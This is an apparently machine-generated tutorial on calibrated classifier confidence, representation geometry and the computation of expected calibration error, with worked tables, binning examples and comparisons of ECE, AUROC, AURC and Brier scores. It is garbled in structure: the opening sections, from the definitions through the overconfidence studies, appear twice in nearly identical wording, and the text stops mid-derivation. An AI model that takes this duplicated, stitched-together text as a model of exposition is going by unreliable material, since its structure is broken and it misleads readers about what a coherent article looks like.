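# Calibrated Classification Confidence from Representation Geometry, and Expected Calibration Error

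## What are calibrated confidence and representation space?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or assign a skin lesion to one of seven diagnoses. Most classifiers also give each prediction a confidence, which is an estimate of the probability that the predicted class is correct. People use this number to decide which predictions to act on and which to pass to a human. This works only if the confidence is calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the predictions made at 80% confidence are correct.

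Confidence usually comes from the classifier's final output, but it can also be estimated from the network's internal representations. Before producing an output, a neural network turns the input into a series of long lists of numbers, and each list marks a point in a space of many dimensions. Inputs that the network processes in similar ways tend to land near one another. Comparing where a new input lands with where inputs with known labels land can therefore help estimate how likely the network is to be right. "Representation geometry" refers to the distances, directions and densities in that space.

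### One input, step by step

A network that classifies photographs as cat, dog or horse receives each photograph as an array of pixel values. The first layer multiplies these values by learned weights, adds learned offsets and applies a simple function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each later layer does the same to the output of the layer before it. The vector of numbers that a layer computes for an input is that layer's representation of the input, also called an activation vector or embedding. If a layer outputs 512 numbers, each photograph becomes a point in a 512-dimensional representation space. Every layer has its own space, so the distance between two photographs means little unless the layer is specified.

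The last step is usually linear. In the notation of Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, a feature extractor h turns the input x into a representation h(x), and a weight matrix W turns the representation into the product h(x)W, which has one number per class. These numbers are the logits. They can take any value, positive or negative, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

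p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_k is the logit of class k and K is the number of classes. Suppose the cat photograph gets logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The predicted class is cat, which has the largest probability, and the confidence is that probability, 0.84. This maximum softmax probability is the baseline that geometric methods need to improve on.

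### What calibration requires

The standard definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

The probability is taken over the whole population of inputs, so calibration describes a set of predictions rather than a single one. The photograph either shows a cat or it doesn't, so a confidence of 0.84 can be judged only by the accuracy over many similar cases. Finite data don't allow an exact check, because confidence varies continuously and few inputs share exactly the same value. Researchers instead group predictions of similar confidence and report the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

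This definition covers only the top prediction. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) presents both this definition and a stricter one that covers every class probability. Under the stricter definition, among all inputs that receive the same list of probabilities, each class must occur as often as its listed probability. Suppose 1,000 photographs all receive 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for horse, and 600 show cats, 100 show dogs and 300 show horses. The top prediction is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who relied on the horse probability to rule out horses would be wrong three times as often as expected. Because confidence concerns only the predicted class, the relevant condition is the weaker one, called top-label calibration.

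### Correcting confidence after training

Post-hoc calibration fits a map from a trained network's scores to probabilities without changing the network. This requires a calibration set of labelled examples that the network did not train on, because a large network may classify nearly all its training examples correctly. A map fitted to those examples would then give almost every prediction a confidence close to 100%. For CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues trained on 45,000 images, held out 5,000 for calibration and tested on 10,000 others.

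Temperature scaling is the simplest such map. It divides all logits by one number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the cat photograph's logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and its confidence drops from 0.84 to 0.63. A larger T pushes the confidence towards 1/K, and a T below 1 pushes it up towards certainty. One chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration set, where log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. The largest logit stays the largest whatever T is, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change. (With three or more classes, T can still change which of two different inputs has the higher confidence.)

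Platt scaling, an older method for two-class problems, turns a score z into the probability σ(az + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is an S-shaped curve and a and b are fitted numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling in the two-class case is Platt scaling with b fixed at zero. More flexible methods include histogram binning, which replaces each score with the frequency observed in its bin, and isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases.

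More flexible calibration methods did not generally work better in Guo and colleagues' experiments. A 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53% on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling cut this to 1.26% and isotonic regression to 4.99%. Matrix scaling, which applies a full linear transformation to the logits and has about 10,000 parameters to fit on 5,000 images, raised the ECE to 25.49%.

### How well calibrated are neural networks?

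Calibration became a busy research topic when Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were overconfident. They compared the ResNet with a five-layer network of a much older design, whose average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was far higher than its accuracy, and most of the networks they tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%. Greater depth and width were associated with worse calibration, though they did not claim to have shown causes. They suggested a plausible mechanism, which is that once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the same test images got worse.

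Four years later the trend looked less general. Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image models from 16 families and found that some of the newest, notably the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were both accurate and well calibrated. Neither uses convolutions, the small sliding filters that ResNets rely on. Within a family, larger models still tended to have somewhat higher calibration error, but they were also more accurate. The amount of pretraining data made no consistent difference. For example, one network had an ECE of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 after temperature scaling when pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. By elimination, they suspected that architecture explained the differences in calibration between families.

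*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that three more recent image models were all underconfident, rather than overconfident, on ImageNet, the standard 1,000-class benchmark. One of them, ConvNeXt, had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for a Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling reduced the two ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, so most of ConvNeXt's miscalibration was uniform underconfidence, which adjusting a single number could correct. On four sets of medical images, however, the convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers, which is some evidence against the idea that removing convolutions is what improves calibration.

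Fine-tuned language models still show the old pattern. Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B, an open language model, further on multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Challenge set. It reached 81.31% accuracy with an ECE of 17.24%. If that gap is all overconfidence, the model's average confidence was around 98.5%. Calibration was at its best early in the fine-tuning and then deteriorated while accuracy barely improved. (These studies compute ECE with different groupings, so comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between them.)

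So I would not expect a general answer to whether "modern networks" are overconfident.

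## What are calibrated confidence and representation space?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as one of seven diagnoses for a skin lesion or one of four answers to an exam question. Most classifiers also give each prediction a confidence, which is an estimate of the probability that the prediction is correct. People use this number to decide which predictions to act on and which to pass to a human. It is useful for this only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct.

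Confidence usually comes from the classifier's final output, but it can also be estimated from the network's intermediate computations. Before producing an output, a neural network turns the input into a series of long lists of numbers, each marking a point in a space of many dimensions. Inputs that the network processes in similar ways tend to land near one another, so a new input's position relative to labelled examples can help estimate how likely the network is to be right. "Representation geometry" refers to the distances, directions and densities in that space.

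### One input, step by step

A network that classifies photographs as cat, dog or horse receives a photograph of a cat as an array of pixel values. The first layer multiplies these values by learned weights, adds learned offsets and applies a simple function such as the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The next layer does the same to the result, and so on. A layer's representation of an input, also called an activation vector or embedding, is the vector of numbers the layer computes for that input. If a layer outputs 512 numbers, each photograph becomes a point in a 512-dimensional representation space. Each layer has its own space, so the distance between two photographs depends on which layer is used.

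The last step is usually linear. In the notation of Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, a feature extractor h turns the input x into a representation h(x), and a weight matrix W turns the representation into the product h(x)W, which has one number per class. These numbers are the logits. They can take any value, positive or negative, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

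p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_k is the logit of class k and K is the number of classes. Suppose the cat photograph gets logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse. Softmax converts these to probabilities of roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model predicts cat, the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability, 0.84. This maximum softmax probability is the usual baseline for other confidence estimates.

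### What calibration requires

A standard definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Calibration is defined over the whole population of inputs, so a single prediction can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. The photograph either shows a cat or doesn't, so testing a confidence of 0.84 takes many predictions made at that confidence, and about 84% of them should be correct. Researchers can't check calibration exactly with finite data, because confidence varies continuously and few inputs share exactly the same value. They instead group predictions of similar confidence and report the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups, weighted by group size.

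This definition covers only the top prediction. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) sets out both this definition and a stricter one that covers every class probability. Under the stricter definition, among all inputs that receive a given list of probabilities, each class must occur as often as its entry in the list. Suppose 1,000 photographs all receive 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for horse, and that 600 show cats, 100 show dogs and 300 show horses. The top prediction is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who relied on the 0.1 to rule out horses would be wrong three times as often as expected. Since confidence concerns only the predicted class, the weaker condition, top-label calibration, is the relevant one.

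### Correcting confidence after training

Post-hoc calibration fits a map from a trained network's scores to probabilities, without changing the network. Fitting the map requires labelled examples that the network did not train on, called the calibration set. Training examples are unsuitable because a large network may classify nearly all of them correctly, and a map fitted to them would then give almost every prediction a probability close to 100%. For CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues trained on 45,000 images, held out 5,000 for calibration and tested on another 10,000.

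Temperature scaling is the simplest such map. It divides all logits by one number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the cat photograph's logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and its confidence drops from 0.84 to 0.63. A larger T pushes the confidence towards 1/K, and a T below 1 pushes it up towards certainty. One chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration set, where log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. The largest logit stays the largest whatever T is, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change. (With three or more classes, T can still change which of two different inputs has the higher confidence.)

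Platt scaling, an older method for two-class problems, turns a score z into the probability σ(az + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is an S-shaped curve and a and b are fitted numbers. With two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b fixed at zero, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. More flexible maps include histogram binning, which replaces every score in a bin with the frequency observed in that bin, and isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases.

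More flexible calibration methods often gave worse results in the experiments of Guo and colleagues. A 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53% on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling reduced this to 1.26% and isotonic regression reduced it to 4.99%, but matrix scaling raised it to 25.49%. Matrix scaling applies a full linear transformation to the logits, so it has about 10,000 parameters to fit on 5,000 images.

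### How well calibrated are neural networks?

In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that deep networks were overconfident. They compared a ResNet with a five-layer network of a much older design, whose average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Expected calibration error was typically between 4% and 10% across the networks and datasets they tried. Deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, though they did not claim that depth and width were the cause. They offered the plausible explanation that once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising the network's confidence. In one run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting to the log loss.

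Four years later, Minderer and colleagues found that the trend looked less general. Of the 180 image models they measured, from 16 families, some of the newest were both accurate and well calibrated, notably the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer. Neither relies on convolutions, the small sliding filters that a ResNet is built on. Bigger models within a family still tended to have somewhat higher calibration error, but they were also more accurate. The amount of pretraining data made no consistent difference. After temperature scaling, one network had an ECE of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 when pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, respectively. Architecture therefore seemed the most likely explanation for the differences in calibration.

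*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three more recent image models on ImageNet, the standard 1,000-class benchmark, and found them underconfident rather than overconfident. One, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for a Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling reduced the two ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, so most of ConvNeXt's calibration error came from a general underconfidence that adjusting a single number could correct. On four sets of medical images, however, the convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers, which is some evidence against the idea that removing convolutions improves calibration.

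Fine-tuned language models still show the old pattern. Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B, an open language model, further on the multiple-choice questions of a dataset called ARC-Challenge. It reached 81.31% accuracy with an ECE of 17.24%. If that gap is all overconfidence, the model's average confidence was around 98.5%. Calibration was at its best early in the fine-tuning and then deteriorated while accuracy barely improved. Whether a network is overconfident thus seems to depend on how, and on what, its developers trained it. (The studies also group predictions differently when they compute ECE, so comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between them.)

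Outsiders often cannot see the logits of the strongest commercial models, so researchers prompt these models to state a probability in words. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models this way on 200 unpublished four-choice questions. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Five models scored worse than random guessing with a constant confidence of 25%. A stated probability is a different quantity from a softmax output. Representation geometry cannot replace stated probabilities here because it requires even more access to the model's internals than logits do.

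### Why look behind the logits?

Temperature scaling works well, but geometry could add information that the softmax discards. The softmax formula depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 4, 2 and 1 give a confidence of 0.84, and so do logits of −6, −8 and −9. Suppose the second set came from a photograph of a bicycle, with little evidence for any of the three classes. The confidence would still be 0.84, even though all three logits were low.

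Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the stronger result that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 when almost any input x is multiplied by a growing number α. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Once α is large enough, αx stays inside one region. Each logit then changes at a constant rate as α grows, and the rates differ between classes, so the gap between the largest logit and the rest grows without limit and the confidence approaches 1. Temperature scaling does not prevent this, because the gap still grows without limit after it is divided by T.

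The proof needs only a mild condition on the weights, but it also requires inputs that can lie arbitrarily far from the training data. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues note. The theorem shows that nothing in the architecture ties confidence to how familiar an input is, but it does not establish how often this causes trouble in practice. Hein and colleagues also prove a contrasting result for radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. Far from the data, all the logits approach zero and the confidence approaches 1/K.

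The bicycle also illustrates the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the input. For example, a scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9 remains doubtful however many digits the network has trained on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data, and adding such data reduces it. Either kind can make a prediction wrong, so a good confidence score should fall as either increases.

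Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, tested how well softmax outputs track each kind of uncertainty. They trained networks on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous, and then fed in pictures of clothing. Softmax entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, was high for the ambiguous digits, as it should be. For the clothing it was arbitrary, and two networks trained on the same data could give low and high entropy for the same unfamiliar input. The density of training examples around an input's representation separated clothing from digits, but not ambiguous digits from clear ones. Neither measure captures both kinds of uncertainty, which is the basic reason to use a hybrid method that combines geometry with the output probabilities.

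A network may map unfamiliar inputs to the same part of representation space as familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse. No distance or density computed there can then distinguish them. Mukhoti and colleagues found feature collapse in two of the older architectures they tried, but not in a ResNet trained with spectral normalisation. This constraint on the weights encourages a ResNet to keep distances between representations roughly proportional to distances between inputs.

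### From a distance to a probability

Geometric confidence methods measure different things but share two steps. First, they compute a geometric score from an input's representation, such as its distance from the average representation of the predicted class. Then they fit a map from that score to a probability, using examples with known labels. Xie and colleagues, for example, measure the cosine similarity between an input's representation and a prototype for each class, divide the similarities by a fitted scale and apply a softmax. They use the result to guide training rather than as a final confidence.

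The second step is necessary because distance depends on the scale of a layer's outputs, so a large distance doesn't by itself mean low confidence. For example, if the distance is 3.2, multiplying the layer's outputs by ten and dividing the next layer's incoming weights by ten changes the distance to 32 but leaves every logit the same.

Logistic regression, the same S-shaped curve as in Platt scaling, settles the question with data. For each example in the calibration set, record the distance d and whether the prediction was correct. Then choose the numbers a and b that give the lowest log loss for

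P(correct | d) = σ(a + bd).

Suppose the fit gives a = 4 and b = −1. At d = 3.2 the curve gives σ(0.8), or 0.69. For another network the fit might give a = 6 and b = −0.5, and the probability at the same distance would be σ(4.4), or 0.99. With a = 2 and b = −1 it would be 0.23. If the first network's layer is scaled up by ten, the distance of 3.2 becomes 32 and the fitted b becomes −0.1, so the probability is still 0.69. The probability comes from the record of right and wrong predictions at each distance, and the distance is used only to look it up.

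The two steps can also fail separately. Discrimination, meaning how well a score ranks correct predictions above wrong ones, depends only on the first step as long as the map keeps the scores in order, while calibration depends on the second. One example of good ranking with poor calibration comes from a model's stated probabilities rather than from geometry. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of resolving 87 open mathematical conjectures that it had picked itself. Its average estimate was 0.617, but it resolved only nine, or about 10%. Yet a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time (a rough figure, with only nine successes). A fitted map could have lowered the estimates to realistic levels without changing their order.

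The choice of map adds its own assumptions. Logistic regression makes the average fitted probability equal to the base rate, the share of correct predictions in the calibration set, but the fitted probability can still be wrong at particular distances. When b is negative, the curve falls steadily as distance grows. If a network makes many mistakes on inputs very close to a class average, perhaps because of feature collapse, the curve will give those inputs too much confidence. Isotonic regression might do the same, because it also assumes that the probability moves in only one direction.

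## How is expected calibration error computed?

The name "expected calibration error" covers both a property of a classifier and an estimate of that property from test data. The property is the average distance between confidence and accuracy over the whole population of inputs:

E[ |P(correct | confidence) − confidence| ]

The expectation E averages the absolute difference over all confidences, with more weight on those that occur more often.

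To estimate this average from N test predictions, researchers sort them into bins of similar confidence. For each bin b they record the number of predictions n_b, the share that are correct, acc(b), and the mean confidence, conf(b). The estimate is a weighted sum over the bins:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Guo and colleagues show that this sum approximates the expectation on a large test set, much as a row of strips approximates the area under a curve. The approximation can still be poor if accuracy changes sharply within a bin. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) point out in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that when confidence varies continuously, estimating the population value requires assuming that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, an assumption that nobody can verify in practice. Some papers, such as Seedat and Kanan's *Towards calibrated and scalable uncertainty representations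 for neural networks* (2019), nevertheless write the two expressions as equal. Published ECE values are nearly always the binned sum.

### Where the measure comes from

The binned measure comes from Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), who used it in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* to compare methods for correcting the probabilities of two-class classifiers. They used ten bins, and in each bin they compared the mean predicted probability of the positive class with the share of positive cases. In one simulation, a linear classifier had an ECE of 0.28, which Platt scaling left unchanged and their own method reduced to 0.03.

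Two years later, Guo and colleagues extended the measure to many classes by applying it only to the top prediction. They used 15 bins and made ECE their main measure for 19 combinations of network and dataset. Many later papers did the same. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues already called ECE the default choice in both research and industry.

The two versions can give different values even with only two classes. Suppose 100 patients get a 10% probability of disease and 20 of them have it, while another 100 get a 90% probability and all of them have it. In the 2015 formula, both groups are off by 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1. In the top-label version, all 200 predictions have 90% confidence, either in "healthy" or in "ill". Of these, 80 + 100 = 180 are correct, which is 90%, so the ECE is 0.

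### A worked example

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 test predictions. With ten bins of width 0.1, they fall into four bins and leave the other six empty.

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 200 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
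| 0.9–1.0 | 400 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.028 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.054, or 5.4%.

Counting predictions gives the same result. In the top bin, the confidences add up to 380 but only 352 predictions are correct, an excess of 28. The excesses in the four bins are 10, 6, 10 and 28, which add up to 54, and dividing by 1,000 again gives 0.054. The bins only determine which errors can cancel. Overconfident and underconfident predictions offset each other within a bin but not across bins, because the formula takes the absolute value of each bin's gap before adding. In this example, mean confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, so a single bin would give the same answer (a mean confidence of 0.79 minus an accuracy of 0.736).

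The maximum calibration error (MCE), also from the 2015 paper, is the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.07 here. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. But MCE ignores bin size, so a handful of predictions can determine it. After recalibration with the Bayesian binning method, one of their CIFAR-10 networks had an ECE of 0.54% and an MCE of 72.64%. The bin with that largest gap held at most about 75 of the 10,000 test images, since a fuller bin would have pushed the ECE above 0.54%.

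### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the points would lie on the diagonal. The four points in the example, (0.55, 0.50), (0.65, 0.62), (0.85, 0.80) and (0.95, 0.88), all lie below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. Points above it would indicate underconfidence.

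The diagram shows the direction of each error, which ECE discards. If the first three points were the same distances above the diagonal instead of below it, the ECE would still be 0.054. But the diagram doesn't show how many predictions each point represents, so the point for 400 predictions looks no more important than the others. Guo and colleagues print a histogram of confidences with the diagram for this reason. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (Posocco and Bonnefoy, 2021) replaces the points with a smooth curve and recomputes it on resampled test data to get a band of uncertainty around it.

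### How bins change the answer

A model might make 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.72, of which 80 are correct, and 100 at 0.78, of which 70 are correct. With ten bins of width 0.1, all 200 predictions fall in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8. Their mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the ECE is 0. With 20 bins of width 0.05, the two groups fall in separate bins. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.08 in each bin, so the ECE is 0.08.

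Nixon and colleagues constructed a more extreme case, with 450 predictions at 0.52 that are all incorrect and 550 at 0.58 that are all correct. The ECE is 0.003 with 10 bins and 0.465 with 20.

Splitting a bin can never lower the ECE, because it only removes opportunities for errors to cancel. Kumar and colleagues proved that, for the population, the binned error is never larger than the true error. They also measured the effect on an ImageNet network whose confidences they had corrected with Platt scaling. On 25,000 test images, 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02 (using squared gaps), but with finer bins they found that the true value was at least twice as high.

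Using too many bins can make the estimate noisy, though. With one prediction per bin, every bin's accuracy is 0 or 1, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier that always had 80% confidence would get an ECE of about 0.32. The same noise affects any bin with few predictions.

In ordinary use the effect is smaller. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports one model's ECE under several binning rules, averaged over groups of its 1,065 test items. The ECE was 0.133 with 5 equal-width bins, 0.143 with 10, 0.149 with 15 and 0.156 with 20. Temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than isotonic regression under every rule, so the binning didn't change their ranking. But a reader who found 0.133 in one paper and 0.156 in another might wrongly conclude that the models differed. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), going from 20 to 50 bins barely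 changed the ECE of most methods. Segmentation models classify every pixel of an image, so even narrow bins probably contained plenty of predictions.

Guo and colleagues used equal-width bins. Because neural networks tend to be very confident, most predictions fall into the top one or two of these bins, and the rest are nearly empty. Equal-size bins, also called equal-mass or adaptive bins, each hold the same number of predictions, so they are narrow where predictions are dense and wide where they are sparse. Nixon and colleagues recommend equal-size bins because the rankings of recalibration methods depended less on the number of bins. When they varied that number from 10 to 50, the average rank correlation between the rankings was 0.59 with equal-size bins and 0.37 with equal-width ones. However, Posocco and Bonnefoy found that equal-size bins on their own did worse at estimating top-label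 ECE from simulated test sets of 30 to 500 cases. I don't think either scheme is a safe default for every test set.

Researchers don't agree on the number of bins either. For 1,000 predictions, the rule in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives 11 bins, while the square-root rule that Posocco and Bonnefoy tried gives about 32. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a method that keeps adding bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. This method would keep the groups at 0.72 and 0.78 in one bin, because accuracy drops from 0.80 to 0.70 between them, and would therefore report an ECE of 0.

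Confidences that language models state in words are also hard to bin, because they cluster on a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that LLaMA-4-Scout answered "90" on 38.9% of questions. Guo and colleagues' bins include their upper edge, so with ten bins these answers would fall in the 0.8–0.9 bin. If the bins included their lower edge instead, they would fall in the 0.9–1.0 bin. Equal-size bins don't solve this. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "100" on 68.4% of questions, so at least six of ten equal-size bins would contain only 100s, and the choice of which 100s went in which bin would be arbitrary.

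### One class or all of them

Top-label ECE leaves out the probabilities of the classes the model did not predict. *Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) defines classwise ECE, which includes them by treating each class as a separate two-class problem. For the class "dog", the calculation bins all inputs by their predicted probability of "dog" and compares each bin's mean probability with the fraction of its inputs that are dogs. The weighted sum of the gaps is the ECE for that class, and classwise ECE is the average over all classes.

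In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs that all receive the same probabilities, the top-label ECE is 0. The gaps for cat, dog and horse are 0, 0.2 and 0.2, so the classwise ECE is 0.133.

Kull and colleagues found the same pattern in a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. After temperature scaling, a statistical test at the 1% level did not reject top-label calibration, but the network's probabilities were consistently too high for one class and too low for another. A single temperature cannot correct errors that differ between classes. The choice of metric can therefore change which method looks best. When Nixon and colleagues compared eight recalibration methods on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling ranked first by ordinary ECE but third when they computed the error separately for each predicted class.

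Classwise ECE values are also hard to compare between datasets because their maximum depends on the number of classes, K. Each input's predicted probabilities add up to 1, and so do its true labels, so the errors of all K classes together cannot exceed 2 and their average cannot exceed 2/K. This limit is 0.2 for ten classes and 0.002 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Kull and colleagues report a classwise ECE of 0.1857 for their CIFAR-10 network, which would be close to the limit if it were an average. It is more likely a sum over the ten classes, although their printed formula divides by the number of classes.

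The same metric name can refer to different calculations. Nixon and colleagues define "static calibration error" as a classwise measure, but according to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), the widely used code for it pools the classes. Nixon and colleagues also define "adaptive calibration error" (ACE), which uses equal-size bins within each class. The ACE in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* instead gives every non-empty bin the same weight, however few predictions it holds.

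### Absolute or squared gaps

Some researchers square each bin's gap before averaging and then take the square root. In the worked example this gives 0.056, compared with 0.054 for absolute gaps. This version is never smaller than the absolute one, and it is much larger when the error is concentrated in a few predictions. If 1% of predictions are off by 0.5 and the rest are perfectly calibrated, the absolute version gives 0.005 and the squared version gives 0.05. Without the square root, the result would be 0.0025. Kumar and colleagues use squared gaps for most of their results and reserve the name "ECE" for absolute gaps.

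### What a paper needs to report

Two ECE values are comparable only if the calculations behind them match. A paper should therefore state:

- whether the ECE covers the top prediction, the positive class or every class, and whether it sums or averages over classes;
- the number of bins, whether they have equal width or equal size, and how it treats ties and values on a bin edge;
- whether the gaps are absolute or squared, and whether it takes a square root;
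- the number of test predictions, since small test sets bias the estimate, and ideally the number in each bin;
- whether the value is from before or after post-hoc calibration, and which examples the authors used to fit the calibration map;
- whether the value comes from one test set or is an average over several datasets or groups.

It's even better to publish the predicted probabilities and the true label for each test example, so that other researchers can recompute the ECE with their own bins.

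## When does a low expected calibration error mislead?

A classifier that is right on 80% of its inputs can get an ECE of 0 by giving every prediction a confidence of 0.8. All the predictions then fall in one bin, whose mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.8. The confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which predictions to pass to a human, because wrong predictions get the same confidence as right ones.

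Post-hoc calibration can produce a low ECE even when the confidence score is uninformative. Suppose someone replaces a geometric score with a random number unrelated to the input. Logistic regression on a large calibration set would find a slope close to zero and give every prediction roughly the base rate. On new data of the same kind, the ECE would be close to 0. A low ECE after calibration therefore shows that the calibration map fits, but it doesn't show that distances in representation space carry information about errors.

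Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, contrast the constant classifier with an oracle that assigns the best possible confidence, 1 for every correct prediction and 0 for every wrong one. Both have an ECE of 0, so distinguishing them requires a different kind of measure.

### Ranking, and the Brier score

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant classifier gives every prediction the same confidence, so every pair is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5, the same as for a random ranking.

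The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is closer to how people use confidence than expected calibration error is. It is the error rate among the most confident share of predictions, averaged over all shares from 0 to 100%, so lower is better. With ties broken at random, the constant classifier has a 20% error rate at every share, so its AURC is 0.2.

Two other classifiers have the same accuracy, each getting 800 of 1,000 predictions right. Both give higher confidence to a group of 700 predictions, of which 95% are correct, than to the remaining 300, of which 45% are correct. The first classifier assigns confidences of 0.95 and 0.45 to the two groups. The second is overconfident and assigns 0.99 and 0.60.

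| Classifier | ECE | AUROC | AURC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (0.80) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| Two-level, calibrated (0.95 or 0.45) | 0 | 0.83 | 0.075 | 0.108 |
| Two-level, overconfident (0.99 or 0.60) | 0.073 | 0.83 | 0.075 | 0.115 |

The overconfident classifier has the worst ECE, but it is much more useful than the constant one. Someone who acted only on its 700 high-confidence predictions would have a 5% error rate instead of 20%. A fitted map could also correct its two confidence values, but no map can make the constant classifier's confidence distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones.

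AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving all of them would leave the calibrated two-level classifier's AUROC at 0.83 but raise its ECE to 0.4. AURC also ignores the confidences' numerical values, but it depends on accuracy as well as ranking. With 20% errors, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of about 0.02, so a comparison of AURC between classifiers of different accuracy mixes differences in accuracy with differences in ranking quality.

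The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), responds to both calibration and discrimination. Consider a group of predictions with confidence c and accuracy a_g. Their average squared error is

(c − a_g)² + a_g(1 − a_g).

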